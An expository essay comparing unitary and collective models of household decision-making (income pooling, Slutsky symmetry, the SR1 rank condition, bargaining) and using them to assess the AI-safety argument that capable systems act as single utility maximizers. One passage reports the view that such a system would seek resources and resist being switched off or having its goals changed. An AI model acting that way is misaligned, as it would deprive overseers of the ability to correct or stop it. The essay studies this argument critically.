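# Unitary and collective models of the household, and what efficient groups without a single utility function imply for AI systems

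## Why evidence about households bears on what counts as one agent

Economists who study the household ask whether a family behaves like one person with a single set of preferences, or like several people who have to settle their differences. This matters in practice when a government gives money to families with children, because what a family buys may depend on whether the mother or the father receives the money.

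In May 1975 Barbara Castle, then Secretary of State for Social Services, asked the House of Commons to merge two kinds of support for children, a tax allowance that raised the father's take-home pay and a weekly family allowance that mothers collected in cash. The new child benefit would go to the mother. According to Hansard (1975), the record of debates in Parliament, Castle spoke of moving the tax relief "from her husband's pay packet to her purse". She had earlier presented a petition with over 300,000 signatures asking for this. She also gave an illustrative rate, £1.94 a week for each child, at which the reform would cost the Exchequer nothing extra. At that rate many taxpaying couples would have had roughly the same total income as before, and the main change would have been who held the money, which Castle and the petitioners clearly thought mattered.

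Whether they were right depends on what sort of decision maker a family is. Chiappori and Mazzocco (2017), in their survey of the field, *Static and Intertemporal Household Decisions*, raise the same question about cash transfers to poor families in Mexico and Brazil. If a household has one utility function, they explain, it doesn't matter who receives the money, because only the total affects what the household buys. Economists call this prediction income pooling. If husband and wife have their own preferences, and receiving money gives a person more say in decisions, then paying the mother may well change what the family buys.

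The answer also bears on a dispute in AI safety. Some writers argue that any sufficiently capable AI system will act as if it maximized one utility function, because otherwise it would keep incurring avoidable losses. A household is a composite, a system whose parts each have their own preferences. If some households avoid waste without acting like a single maximizer, that argument needs at least an amendment.

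### Acting as if one maximized a utility function

A person has complete preferences if, for any two options, they either prefer one or regard the two as equally good. Preferences are transitive if they carry over from one comparison to the next, so that someone who finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as water, also finds tea at least as good as water.

For any finite list of options, these two properties are enough to represent preferences with numbers. In a list of drinks, each drink's score can be the number of drinks it is at least as good as, including itself. If a person strictly prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, tea scores 3, coffee 2 and water 1, and picking their favourite available drink means picking the highest available score. A utility function is a rule of this kind, which assigns every option a number, with higher numbers for preferred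 options and equal numbers for equally good ones. When the options are certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so 300, 2 and −5 would describe the same person just as well. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual standard is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Preferences must satisfy further conditions for expected utility to represent them.

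The words "as if" matter because nobody has to do any arithmetic. In his 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a hospital administrator who finds it repugnant to put a price on a life. The administrator rearranges a fixed budget until no rearrangement would save more people. Leaving aside projects too large for the budget, an observer could describe the resulting choices as those of someone who pays up to a fixed sum per life, even though the administrator never thought of such a sum.

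Any history of behaviour fits some utility function, because one can always write down a function that ranks that exact history above every other. Katja Grace makes this point in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The claim that something maximizes a utility function therefore has no content until one limits what the function may depend on. For households, economists require that the function rank bundles of goods and leisure, and that it stay the same when prices or income change or when a different person receives the money. With those limits, a household's purchases can contradict the claim.

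### Efficiency when there is more than one person

A choice is Pareto efficient when no affordable alternative makes one member better off and none worse off. This criterion rules out waste but not unfairness, so a couple that spends everything on the husband may be efficient, provided that no change would help the wife without making him worse off.

For a single person with complete preferences, efficiency and maximization are equivalent, because if no affordable option is better for that person, they have already picked a best one. But a couple can have many efficient choices, some better for her and others better for him, and efficiency alone does not determine which one they should take. The choice has to depend on something else, such as a bargain, a habit, or perhaps who earned the money that month.

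An invented example shows how much the two ideas can differ. Suppose each spouse cares only about what the couple spends on him or her, and in each of two weeks the couple has only two ways to spend its money. The state pays a benefit to the wife in the first week and to the husband in the second, and whoever receives it has the greater say in the choice.

| | The couple chose | The couple turned down |
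|---|---|---|
| Week 1, benefit paid to her | £70 on her, £30 on him | £30 on her, £75 on him |
| Week 2, benefit paid to him | £30 on her, £70 on him | £75 on her, £30 on him |

Each choice is Pareto efficient on its own, because the alternative would have left one of them worse off. In week 1 the alternative would have given him £45 more but her £40 less, and in week 2 it would have given her £45 more but him £40 less.

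No single utility function can explain the choices in both weeks, assuming only that its value goes up when the couple spends more on one spouse and no less on the other. The week 1 choice implies that £70 for her and £30 for him scores at least as high as £30 for her and £75 for him. That must score higher than £30 for her and £70 for him, since he gets more and she gets the same. The week 2 choice implies that £30 for her and £70 for him scores at least as high as £75 for her and £30 for him, which must score higher than £70 for her and £30 for him. Together, these rankings require £70 for her and £30 for him to score higher than itself, which is impossible.

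Chiappori and Mazzocco point out that an efficient couple behaves like one person with one utility function if the balance of power between the spouses never changes. Economists can tell an efficient couple from one person only when something shifts that balance, which is why they care so much about who receives a benefit.

Over the two weeks, the couple spent £100 on each spouse. If they had taken the other option both times, they would have spent £105 on each. Unless they care a good deal about which week the money comes in, both spouses are £5 worse off, even though neither choice was wasteful on its own. A household can therefore be efficient in every decision and still be inefficient over time. Anyone who says that a group "wastes nothing" has to specify whether they mean each decision separately or all of its decisions together.

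### The coherence argument

The argument about AI starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can bring. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. Holding a mushroom slice, they pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swap for onions and back to mushrooms for free. They end up with the slice they started with and a penny less. Philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump. No utility function can represent these preferences, because it would have to score each topping higher than the next, all the way round the circle.

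Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, an entry in an online reference work, generalizes from cases like this one: if no consistent ranking of outcomes fits an agent's behaviour, then the agent must be following a strategy when a strictly better one was open to it. Applied to AI systems, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A system that does not act as if it maximized one utility function will accept avoidable losses. At some point it will follow one course when another was no worse in any respect that it cares about, and better in at least one.
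2. A sufficiently capable system will notice losses of this kind and change its behaviour so as to avoid them.
3. Future AI systems will be capable enough for this to apply to them.

The conclusion is that future AI systems will act as if they maximized one utility function. People in AI safety care about this because, they often add, such a system would probably seek resources and resist attempts to switch it off or change its goals.

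Any of the premises can be disputed, and AI Impacts doubts the second. Before a system reforms itself, it has to detect the inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make the problem worth attention, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to change its own preferences. Grace concludes that there is some pressure towards coherence, but that it may often be too weak to matter.

Evidence about households bears on the first premise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who disputes in *There are no coherence theorems* that any theorem supports this premise, quotes a very strong version of it: every system either acts like a maximizer of expected utility or wastes resources in a way that is not Pareto efficient. A household that had no single utility function and wasted nothing would do neither. Because the claim covers every system, one such household would refute it as it stands.

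The counterexample would not refute Grace's weaker claim that there is some pressure towards coherence, since that claim allows for an exception or two. A defender of the argument could also object to how the counterexample counts losses. An avoidable loss for one person is a loss by that person's own preferences, whereas the Pareto test for a couple counts losses to its members. Someone might reply that the couple as such has no preferences, so it was never one agent and the premise does not apply to it. But then the argument would not apply to any AI system that is itself a composite, unless somebody first shows that the parts must merge into one agent.

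The more serious worry is that the invented couple is an exception to the first premise only if one judges each week separately, since over the fortnight they lost £5 each. AI Impacts has a comparison that fits them rather well, of two people who want to drive to different places and keep swapping seats at the wheel. They will not get as far in any direction as either would alone. So besides finding a household that breaks the rules for a single utility function, one has to find out whether its members alternate control in this way or have some arrangement that prevents it.

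### Why households suit the test

Many groups lack a single set of preferences, including companies, parliaments and most committees. Households are easier to study than any of these, partly because they are small. In many households two adults make the decisions, whereas in a large company it can be hard to list the people whose preferences count.

There is also reason to expect couples to be good at avoiding waste. Chiappori and Mazzocco note that spouses live together for a long time, so each generally knows what the other wants and does. They can hold each other to agreements through affection and trust, social norms, legal contracts, or the knowledge that anyone who cheats will have to keep living with the other. If no couples were efficient without a single utility function, it would be hard to be optimistic about finding such a group elsewhere.

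These reasons for expecting efficiency do not guarantee it. The game theory results that link repeated interaction to efficient outcomes apply essentially to interactions that go on forever, and marriages do not. Efficiency over a lifetime also requires spouses to commit to future decisions, and Chiappori and Mazzocco accept that spouses may be unable to do this. Waste can easily arise even within a single week. Suppose a husband and wife each decide alone how much to spend on heating the home. Each weighs the cost against their own comfort and ignores the other's, so the home may end up colder than both would have agreed to pay for. A real household could therefore fail a test for efficiency.

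Governments have also surveyed what households buy for decades, and the British survey covers the years when child benefit came in. Reforms like this are useful to researchers because they move money from one spouse to the other for reasons unrelated to any particular couple's tastes. The surveys usually don't record which member consumed what the household bought, and no survey measures how much say each spouse has, so researchers have to infer both.

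Data on single people can help explain why couples fail a test of demand theory. Browning and Chiappori (1998) begin *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* by noting that the standard theory of demand concerns individuals, yet empirical work usually applies it to households with more than one member. If couples fail a test of that theory, the fault might lie in the data or in the theory's account of how anyone chooses, but then people who live alone should fail too. If people who live alone pass the same test on the same survey, the likelier explanation is that couples fail because they are two people. Researchers who study companies or parliaments have no such control group, since they cannot observe, for example, a parliament with one member.

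Is the household an efficient group without a single utility function, and if so, what does that imply for AI systems?

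## The household as one utility maximizer

The unitary model treats a household as a single shopper. Write q₁, …, qₙ for the quantities of n goods that the household buys, p₁, …, pₙ for their prices and x for the total it has to spend. The household then solves this problem:

maximize U(q₁, …, qₙ) subject to p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ = x

Each member's leisure can be one of the goods. Its price is that member's wage, since an hour off costs an hour's pay, and x then includes everything the members could earn if they never took time off. As before, U can't depend on prices, on x or on any distribution factor. A distribution factor is any variable that changes the members' power but not their preferences or the household's budget.

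### What the model predicts

Let y_A and y_B be the incomes that the wife and the husband receive from sources other than work, such as benefits or interest. They affect the problem only through x, and x contains only their sum. So for every good i,

∂qᵢ/∂y_A = ∂qᵢ/∂y_B

This is income pooling in symbols. The comparison is less clean for wages, because a rise in the wife's wage also makes her time off more expensive.

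The other prediction concerns prices. When petrol goes up, a household changes what it buys partly because petrol now costs more relative to other things and partly because the household is poorer. To isolate the first effect, economists imagine giving the household just enough money to make up for the rise. A penny on the price of good j costs the household qⱼ pennies, so the compensated response of good i to price j is

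sᵢⱼ = ∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂qᵢ/∂x

The Slutsky matrix is the n-by-n table of these numbers. In the unitary model it is symmetric, which means that sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ. If raising the price of petrol by a penny a litre leads a compensated household to buy three more bus tickets a year, then raising the price of a bus ticket by a penny must lead it to buy three more litres of petrol a year.

To prove that sᵢⱼ = sⱼᵢ, let e be the least money the household needs to reach a given level of utility. If the price of good i rises by a penny, e rises by a penny for each unit of good i in the cheapest bundle, so the compensated demand for good i is the derivative of e with respect to pᵢ. Then sᵢⱼ is the derivative of e with respect to pᵢ and then pⱼ, and sⱼᵢ is the same derivative taken in the opposite order. The two are equal if e is smooth.

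The matrix is also negative semidefinite. For any small price changes v₁, …, vₙ, the sum of all the terms vᵢsᵢⱼvⱼ is zero or less. So if only one price rises, a compensated household never buys more of that good. To see why, suppose that bundle a is the cheapest way to reach some level of utility at the old prices, and bundle b is the cheapest at the new ones. Then a costs no more than b at the old prices, and b costs no more than a at the new prices. Adding the two inequalities shows that the household does not, on balance, shift toward the goods that became more expensive.

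These conditions capture everything the model implies about prices. Browning, Chiappori and Lechene (2006), in *Collective and unitary models*, cite a proof that if a household's demands satisfy the Slutsky conditions, some utility function explains them. The proof assumes that the household spends its whole budget and buys the same quantities when all prices and the budget double. Researchers test income pooling more often, partly because the test doesn't require price variation, which Chiappori and Mazzocco describe as notoriously hard to obtain.

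### Ways for several people to share one utility function

Individuals have preferences, so anyone who writes down a utility function for a household should explain how the members' preferences combine to produce it. Lancaster (1975), in *The Theory of Household Behavior*, thought that economists who treated the household as one person were tacitly assuming either that one member dictates its choices or that all members have identical preferences.

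If the household has a dictator, its utility function is the dictator's. The dictator may be unselfish and spend a good deal on the others. But the same person has to stay in charge, no matter who receives the money.

Two spouses with identical preferences may still not behave like one consumer. They will agree about things they share, such as heating, but each may want food and clothing for himself or herself. Suppose that both spend their first £60 a week on food and anything beyond that on wine. If each has £60, the couple buys £120 of food and no wine. If she has £100 and he has £20, they buy £80 of food and £40 of wine. Their purchases depend on how the money is divided, even though their tastes and total income are unchanged. Varian's *Social Indifference Curves and Aggregate Demand* (1981) therefore lists identical preferences together with identical incomes as a condition for a group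 to look like one consumer. Browning and his co-authors give a condition under which the division of money doesn't matter: both members must spend an extra pound in the same way, however much each already has. Their tastes can then differ in other respects. Few pairs of preferences satisfy this condition exactly, although people who marry someone similar may come close.

Lancaster points out that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem applies to families whose members disagree, just as it does to electorates. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking while meeting three further requirements: the group prefers whatever everyone prefers, its ranking of two options depends only on how members rank those two, and there is no dictator. Lancaster argues that families can avoid this problem because members know more about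 each other than how each ranks the options. They can take account of how strongly each person feels and how much each person should count.

In what he called a parable, Samuelson (1956, *Social Indifference Curves*) had the household maximize a welfare function W(u_A, u_B) that rises with each member's utility. For any total bundle q, let V(q) be the highest W the couple can reach by dividing q between them. V depends only on q, and the couple picks the affordable bundle with the highest V, so V is a utility function for the household. The couple can do this by dividing their money so that an extra pound would raise W equally whichever spouse got it, and then shopping separately.

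This works only if W stays the same when prices and incomes change. Chiappori and Donni (2009) observe in *Non-unitary Models of Household Behavior* that this rules out bargaining in which a person's power depends on his or her wage or income. If a pay rise gives the wife more say, W changes, and V changes with it.

The couple must also be willing to move money between themselves. Varian proves a version of Samuelson's result for a government that maximizes a fixed welfare function, but finds it hard to believe that governments redistribute through simple lump-sum transfers. Spouses can do this more easily, but some keep their money separate. Lancaster calculates how much of the symmetry in demand remains if they do. With n goods and m members who shop independently, (n − m)(n − m − 1)/2 restrictions remain. For ten goods, that is 36 for one person and 28 for a couple. The combined demand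 of two people who never coordinate can therefore closely resemble one consumer's demand, which makes the two cases harder to distinguish in a test.

### Selfish members and a generous head

Gary Becker objected that Samuelson had assumed the household's welfare function instead of deriving it from how families make decisions. In 1974 he proposed the rotten kid theorem. Becker claimed that if a caring head of household gives money to every other member, even selfish members will act to maximize the family's total income. He thought the argument could also apply to a couple in which one spouse earned much more than the other.

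Bergstrom (2005), in *The Rotten Kid Theorem*, presents the argument as a two-stage game. The children first choose actions that affect everyone's earnings. The parent then divides the family's income, and wants each child to consume more when the family is richer. Suppose a parent earns £800 a week, two children earn £100 each, and the parent always wants each child to consume a quarter of the total. The parent gives each child £150, so each consumes £250. If one child could earn an extra £20 but this would cost the parent £60, the family's income would fall to £960 and the child's consumption to £240, so even an entirely selfish child would refuse.

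The result depends on the parent being rich enough to make gifts to everyone. If the parent earned £200 and the children £400 each, the parent would still like each child to consume £250, but would have no way to take money from them. The parent would give nothing, and a child who gained £20 at the parent's expense would keep it.

The theorem also fails when children care about anything besides consumption. In the first family, a child who gives up £40 of earnings for an afternoon off loses only £10 of consumption, because the others bear the rest. The child will therefore tend to take too much time off. Bergstrom cites other failures when people choose between spending now and later, and when families face all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to move or have a child.

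Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, worked out what the theorem requires. Write a for the list of everyone's actions and xᵢ for child i's spending on consumption. Each child's utility must take the form

uᵢ = A(a)xᵢ + Bᵢ(a)

The factor A(a) must be the same for every child, so actions may change how much utility a pound provides, but only by the same amount for each child. The sum of the children's utilities then depends on their actions but not on how the parent divides the money. If the parent wants every child to be better off when that sum is larger, each child gains by making it as large as possible. Without the common factor, a child might choose an action that shrinks the sum but means the parent needs less money to raise that child's utility than a sibling's. *The Rotten Kid Theorem and Almost Transferable Utility* (2015) extends the result to some utility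 functions outside this form, but also requires the parent to treat the children's utilities as substitutes for one another.

### Transferable utility

Bergstrom's condition is a version of transferable utility. Two people have transferable utility if we can choose their utility functions so that, for any given prices and income, every efficient outcome has the same sum u_A + u_B. Either person can then give up one unit of utility to raise the other's by one unit. An efficient couple therefore maximizes this sum, and power affects only how they divide it.

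Suppose a heating repair costs £100 and is worth £70 to the wife and £50 to the husband, however much money each has. An efficient couple will pay for it, because they can split the bill in a way that leaves both better off. A more powerful husband may pay less, but the couple still buys the repair. Chiappori and Mazzocco conclude that with transferable utility, every model of an efficient household reduces to the unitary one.

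This no longer holds if the value of the repair depends on who has the money. A wife with little to spend on herself might give up only £20 for a warmer house. The repair would then be worth £70 to the couple, and they wouldn't buy it. For the result to hold in general, once the couple has settled on what to share, each person's utility must rise in a straight line with the money he or she has left, and the slope must be the same for both. This condition would fail if each spouse spent part of any extra money on his or her own clothes and a survey recorded men's and women's clothing separately.

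### Pooling without a single utility function, and the reverse

Browning, Chiappori and Lechene argue that income pooling is neither necessary nor sufficient for the unitary model, in which a household acts as if it had one utility function. Their argument uses the Pareto weight, a number μ between 0 and 1 that measures how much the wife's utility, u_A, counts relative to her husband's, u_B. An efficient couple can be described as maximizing μu_A + (1 − μ)u_B.

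A couple's purchases can satisfy the Slutsky conditions even when pooling fails. Suppose the wife would spend 80% of any money she had on food and the husband 40%, whatever the prices. With standard (logarithmic) utility functions for such people, the couple divides its budget in proportion to their weights. Food gets 60% of the budget if the wife's weight, μ, is 0.5, and 70% if μ is 0.75. Now let μ be 0.75 when the state pays a benefit to her and 0.5 when it pays him. Pooling fails because moving the benefit changes what they buy. But as long as the same person receives it, μ doesn't change when prices do, and the couple's purchases satisfy the Slutsky conditions.

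A couple can also pool its income without satisfying symmetry. Suppose the wife buys the food and the husband buys the fuel, and her weight in their decisions rises when food becomes more expensive relative to fuel. The couple pools its income, because who receives it makes no difference. But a higher food price also affects how much clothing they buy, because it gives her more say. A higher clothing price doesn't change anyone's say, so it has no matching effect on how much food they buy, which violates symmetry. Browning and colleagues doubt that any real couple's weights depend only on prices and total spending.

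| The weight depends on | Income pooling | Slutsky conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Prices or total spending, and who receives the income | Fails | Fail |
| Prices or total spending only | Holds | Fail |
| Who receives the income only | Fails | Hold |
| Nothing | Holds | Hold |

The table describes the general case; with transferable utility, both conditions hold regardless of how the weight varies. Economists disagree about what to call the third kind of household. Browning and colleagues would call it unitary because, for any given division of income, a single utility function explains its purchases. Chiappori and Mazzocco's definition excludes it because that function changes when someone else receives the money. A failure of pooling is therefore evidence against the unitary model in this stricter sense, but doesn't show that the household violates the Slutsky conditions.

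If the weight is constant, so that the couple's balance of power never changes, the household passes both tests on either definition, and the weighted sum is one of Samuelson's fixed welfare functions. With μ at 0.5, the couple in the food example buys exactly what a single person who always spent 60% of their money on food would buy. Defenders and critics of the unitary model could therefore agree that spouses have different tastes and waste nothing, but still disagree about whether the weights change.

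Even a large reform may not change what a couple buys. Browning and colleagues give an example in which the weight rises with a distribution factor until the factor reaches 0.25, stays at 0.5 until the factor reaches 0.75, and then rises again. If the factor were the wife's share of the couple's income, raising her share from 30% to 70% would leave their purchases unchanged, while raising it from 10% to 20% could change them.

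## The household as several people who reach efficient outcomes

An efficient couple whose Pareto weight never changes is indistinguishable from one person. The collective model keeps the efficiency but lets the weight move. Pierre-André Chiappori introduced it in *Rational Household Labor Supply* (1988), where he treated the household as two people who make Pareto-efficient decisions and assumed nothing about how they reach them. Their choice solves this problem:

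maximize μu_A + (1 − μ)u_B subject to p₁q₁ + … + pₙqₙ = x

Here μ may depend on prices, on total spending x and on distribution factors such as who receives a benefit.

Maximizing a weighted sum leads to efficiency because, if μ lies strictly between 0 and 1, any alternative that made one spouse better off and the other no worse off would have a higher sum, so the couple would already have chosen it. A graph of all the pairs of utilities the couple can afford, with hers on one axis and his on the other, shows why every efficient choice also maximizes some weighted sum. The outer edge is the Pareto frontier, along which neither can gain unless the other loses. If the frontier has no dents, each point on it has a straight line that touches the frontier there without cutting through it, and the slope of that line gives the weight at which the couple would pick that point. Dents don't arise with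 the usual utility functions, in which each extra unit of a good adds less than the one before.

The size of μ depends on how one scales the two utilities. Doubling every value of u_A leaves the wife's preferences unchanged, but a smaller μ then describes the same choices. Once the scales are fixed, a rise in μ moves the couple along the frontier towards outcomes she prefers, which economists interpret as a gain in her power.

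The spouses don't have to be selfish, either. Suppose each cares about the other's well-being, as the other judges it. Chiappori and Mazzocco point out that any efficient choice for this couple would also be efficient if both were selfish, since a change that improved both people's own consumption would also make both better off when they care about each other. But a choice that is efficient for selfish spouses can be inefficient for caring ones when one spouse has nearly everything. A husband with £95 of the couple's £100 might be happier if his wife had more of it, in which case a gift to her would benefit both.

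### A couple with two shared goods

Suppose a couple spends all its money on heating and on trips in the family car, and both spouses enjoy every unit of each. Let q₁ be the amount of heating and q₂ the number of trips. The wife cares mostly about heating and the husband mostly about trips:

u_A = 0.8 ln q₁ + 0.2 ln q₂

u_B = 0.2 ln q₁ + 0.8 ln q₂

Someone with a utility function of this kind spends a fixed share of the budget on each good, equal to the coefficient on that good's logarithm. Alone, the wife would spend 80% of the money on heating and the husband 20%. In the weighted sum, the coefficient on ln q₁ is 0.8μ + 0.2(1 − μ) = 0.2 + 0.6μ, so the couple spends that share of the budget on heating.

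Suppose both goods cost £1 a unit and the couple has £100. Any choice between 20 and 80 units of heating is efficient if they spend the rest on trips, because within that range she wants more heating and he wants less. Suppose also that μ is 0.7 when the state pays a benefit to her and 0.3 when it pays the same benefit to him. They buy 62 units of heating and 38 trips in the first case, and 38 units of heating and 62 trips in the second. Income pooling fails because their purchases differ even though their total income is the same, but both choices are efficient.

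The couple behaves even less like a single consumer if μ also responds to prices. For example, they might give more say to whichever spouse suffers more from a price rise, so that μ is 0.9 when heating costs twice as much as a trip and 0.1 when heating costs half as much. Their budget is £100 in both months.

| | Price of heating | Price of a trip | μ | Heating | Trips | Cost of the other month's bundle |
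|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | £2 | £1 | 0.9 | 37 | 26 | £89 |
| February | £1 | £2 | 0.1 | 26 | 37 | £89 |

In January they could have bought February's bundle for £89 and spent the remaining £11 on more of both goods. A single utility function that rises with both goods would therefore have to rank January's bundle above February's. But in February they turned down January's bundle when it too cost £89, so the same function would also have to rank February's bundle above January's, which is impossible. Each month's choice is still efficient, though both spouses would have done better over the two months with an equal say in each.

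This couple can buy more of something because its price has gone up. Suppose μ is 0.5 when prices are equal, so they start with 50 units of each good. Heating then doubles in price, and the government gives them £50 so that they can still afford what they bought before. If μ is now 0.9, they spend £111 of their £150 on 55.5 units of heating and the rest on 39 trips. A single consumer who received the same compensation would never buy more heating.

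The husband is now worse off than before the price rise, although the household received enough money to keep both spouses as well off as they were. *The Economics of the Family* (Browning, Chiappori and Weiss, 2010) calls a payment that is just enough to do this only "potentially compensating", because the household may divide the gains and losses differently.

### Couples who bargain and couples who don't cooperate

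The collective model says only that the couple ends up somewhere on the frontier. Bargaining models go further and say where. In the early 1980s Marilyn Manser and Murray Brown, and separately Marjorie McElroy and Mary Jean Horney, applied John Nash's solution to the bargaining problem to households. Let t_A and t_B be the utilities that the spouses would get if they failed to agree, which economists call their threat points. Nash's solution is the affordable outcome that maximizes

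(u_A − t_A)(u_B − t_B)

The outcome is efficient, so it also solves the collective problem for some weight. Setting the change in the product to zero gives that weight:

μ/(1 − μ) = (u_B − t_B)/(u_A − t_A)

Maximizing the product of the spouses' gains from an agreement gives more weight to the spouse who gains less. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006), in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*, note that this product is not a household utility function in the unitary sense, because the threat points typically move with prices, incomes and distribution factors.

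Economists disagree about what happens when a couple fails to agree. The couple might divorce, or they might stay married but stop cooperating, each paying only for what custom assigns to him or her. The difference matters for policy because a more generous benefit for single mothers strengthens the bargaining position of a wife who could credibly leave, but does little for one whose only alternative is an uncooperative marriage. Chiappori and Mazzocco think evidence has to settle the question because theory can't. They also cite a proof that any efficient way of making decisions can be written as Nash bargaining with suitably chosen threat points. Assuming that a couple uses Nash bargaining therefore adds no prediction beyond efficiency unless one also specifies the threat points.

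Noncooperative models drop the assumption that households reach efficient outcomes. In these models, each spouse spends his or her own money and takes the other's spending as given. Suppose that each has £60 to divide between shared heating and private spending, and that each spouse's utility is the logarithm of total heating plus the logarithm of his or her own private spending. Each will contribute £20 to the heating, which leaves them with £40 of heating in total and £40 of private spending each. If both contributed £30, they would have £60 of heating and £30 of private spending each. Both would prefer this, because the sum of two logarithms rises with the product of the numbers, and 60 × 30 = 1,800 is more than 40 × 40 = 1,600. But neither will contribute more alone, because each considers only his or her own benefit from the heating.

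Couples who don't cooperate can still reach an efficient outcome. Chiappori and Mazzocco report Browning's result that this happens when every good is shared, as it is for the couple with the heating and the car. Suppose this couple never discusses money, and she has £62 and he has £38. She spends all of hers on heating, since she would like 80 units, and he spends all of his on trips. They end up with the same bundle that an efficient couple with a weight of 0.7 would choose.

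An uncooperative couple can also pass the test of income pooling, which many efficient couples would fail. If she has £15 and he has £85, he buys the 80 trips he wants and adds £5 to her £15 of heating. If £3 of her income goes to him instead, he adds £8 to her £12, and the household's purchases don't change.

When two spouses are selfish and share no goods, they need very little coordination to reach an efficient outcome. They can divide their income however they like, and then each can shop and work as he or she pleases. Nothing that one buys affects the other, so no further agreement could help them both. In Chiappori (1989), *Collective Labour Supply and Welfare*, a sharing rule describes this division of income. Data on how much the spouses work are enough to recover their preferences and the sharing rule "up to a constant". An economist might therefore learn that £10 more for the household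 raises the wife's share by £6, but not whether her share rose from £40 to £46 or from £50 to £56. When some goods are shared, the couple has to choose those together first and then divide what is left.

### What efficiency implies about prices

Even if μ can respond to anything, the collective model rules out some behaviour, provided that the household buys enough different goods. This is because the weight is a single number, so changing it can only move purchases in one direction or its opposite.

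To see how this restricts demand, imagine holding μ fixed while prices and income change. The couple would then have one unchanging utility function. Write fᵢ(p, x, μ) for the amount of good i that they would buy, and σᵢⱼ for its compensated response to the price of good j:

σᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ + fⱼ ∂fᵢ/∂x

These responses satisfy all the Slutsky conditions, so σᵢⱼ = σⱼᵢ. But nobody can observe them directly, because a change in prices may also change μ. If distribution factors stay the same, a survey records

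qᵢ(p, x) = fᵢ(p, x, μ(p, x))

By the chain rule, the observed responses are

∂qᵢ/∂pⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ + (∂fᵢ/∂μ)(∂μ/∂pⱼ)

∂qᵢ/∂x = ∂fᵢ/∂x + (∂fᵢ/∂μ)(∂μ/∂x)

The observed compensated response sᵢⱼ is the first line plus qⱼ times the second. Collecting the terms that contain μ gives

sᵢⱼ = σᵢⱼ + aᵢbⱼ

where aᵢ = ∂fᵢ/∂μ and bⱼ = ∂μ/∂pⱼ + qⱼ ∂μ/∂x. The number aᵢ measures how much more of good i the couple buys when the wife gains power. The number bⱼ measures how much power she gains when good j becomes more expensive and someone compensates the household for it.

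The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of its rows that can be scaled and added to build all its rows. In the matrix with entries aᵢbⱼ, row i is the list b₁, …, bₙ multiplied by aᵢ, so a single row is enough and the rank is at most one. So if two people make efficient decisions, we can split the household's Slutsky matrix into two parts, one that is symmetric and another whose rank is no more than one. Browning and Chiappori derived this condition, which is often called SR1 (symmetry plus rank one).

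A price change moves the couple's frontier, and if μ stayed the same, they would respond as a single consumer does. The price change may also alter μ, which moves them along the frontier. However many goods they buy, any move along the frontier makes one spouse better off and the other worse off.

The symmetric part must also be negative semidefinite, as it is for one consumer. So if several prices change in a combination that leaves μ unchanged after compensation, the couple can't on balance shift towards the goods that have become more expensive. Efficiency implies nothing about small price changes beyond these conditions. Browning and colleagues report a proof by Chiappori and Ivar Ekeland that if any smooth demands satisfy these conditions and the usual budget requirements, one can invent two people whose efficient choices would produce those demands, at least near a given set of prices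 and income.

### Counting goods and decision makers

To test SR1, a researcher can work with the differences dᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − sⱼᵢ. The symmetric part cancels and leaves

dᵢⱼ = aᵢbⱼ − aⱼbᵢ

In matrix notation this is S − S′, where S is the Slutsky matrix and S′ is S with its rows and columns swapped. If the household has one utility function, every entry of S − S′ is zero. If two people choose efficiently, the entries need not be zero, but the rank of S − S′ is at most two, because it is the difference of two matrices of rank at most one.

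The test requires data on at least five goods. A matrix such as S − S′, whose entries change sign when one swaps rows and columns, always has an even rank. Also, since the household spends its whole budget and buys the same things when all prices and the budget double, the entries for one good follow from the others. With n goods, then, only an (n − 1)-by-(n − 1) matrix carries information. For three or four goods its rank can't be more than two, whatever the household does, so this part of the theory has nothing to rule out. For five goods the rank could be four, and SR1 says that it isn't. This comes down to one equation about any four of the five:

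d₁₂d₃₄ − d₁₃d₂₄ + d₁₄d₂₃ = 0

A single utility function requires all six of these differences to be zero. With ten goods, it imposes 36 such equations, while efficiency between two people imposes 21, so the collective model is easier to satisfy.

Researchers can test the model with fewer goods if they know who consumes what. Chiappori's 1988 model had only three goods, the couple's total consumption and each spouse's leisure. He still derived conditions that data could contradict, by assuming that each spouse cared only about his or her own leisure and consumption. When he allowed the spouses to be altruistic, he obtained restrictions only from revealed preference tests, which check observed choices without assuming a formula for demand.

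The same reasoning extends to larger households. If k + 1 people make the decisions, k weights can move independently, so the Slutsky matrix is a symmetric matrix plus one of rank at most k. The rank of S − S′ is then at most 2k, which restricts demand only if there are at least 2k + 3 goods, or seven for a household with three decision-makers.

Browning and colleagues suggest using the rank of the extra matrix to test whether children influence what a family buys. If children matter only because their parents care about them, the family has two decision makers and should satisfy SR1. If a child has independent influence, the matrix may have a rank of two. The rank can only establish a minimum number of decision makers, because a gain in power for the mother and a gain for the child might change the family's purchases in the same way. Chiappori and Mazzocco also cite work by Valérie Lechene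 and Ian Preston showing that couples who don't cooperate produce an extra matrix of rank greater than one. A family that fails SR1 might therefore have either an influential child or parents who spend inefficiently because they don't cooperate.

If the household has enough members, efficiency places no restriction on its purchases. Suppose it has as many members as there are goods, and each member cares about a different good. Every way of spending the whole budget is then efficient, because buying more of one good means buying less of another, which hurts somebody. Browning and colleagues therefore set the limit at n members for n goods. A household with n − 1 members is hardly more constrained. For small price changes, it could produce any demands except those that respond to every compensated change in relative prices by shifting towards what has become more expensive.

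The couple with the heating and the car are two people with two goods, so no record of prices and purchases alone could have shown that they were wasteful. We know they are efficient only because the example specifies their preferences. Real households buy thousands of products, so this limit hardly matters in principle. But researchers usually combine these products into a handful of categories before they estimate anything, and Browning and colleagues warn that this can mean the test rules out very little.

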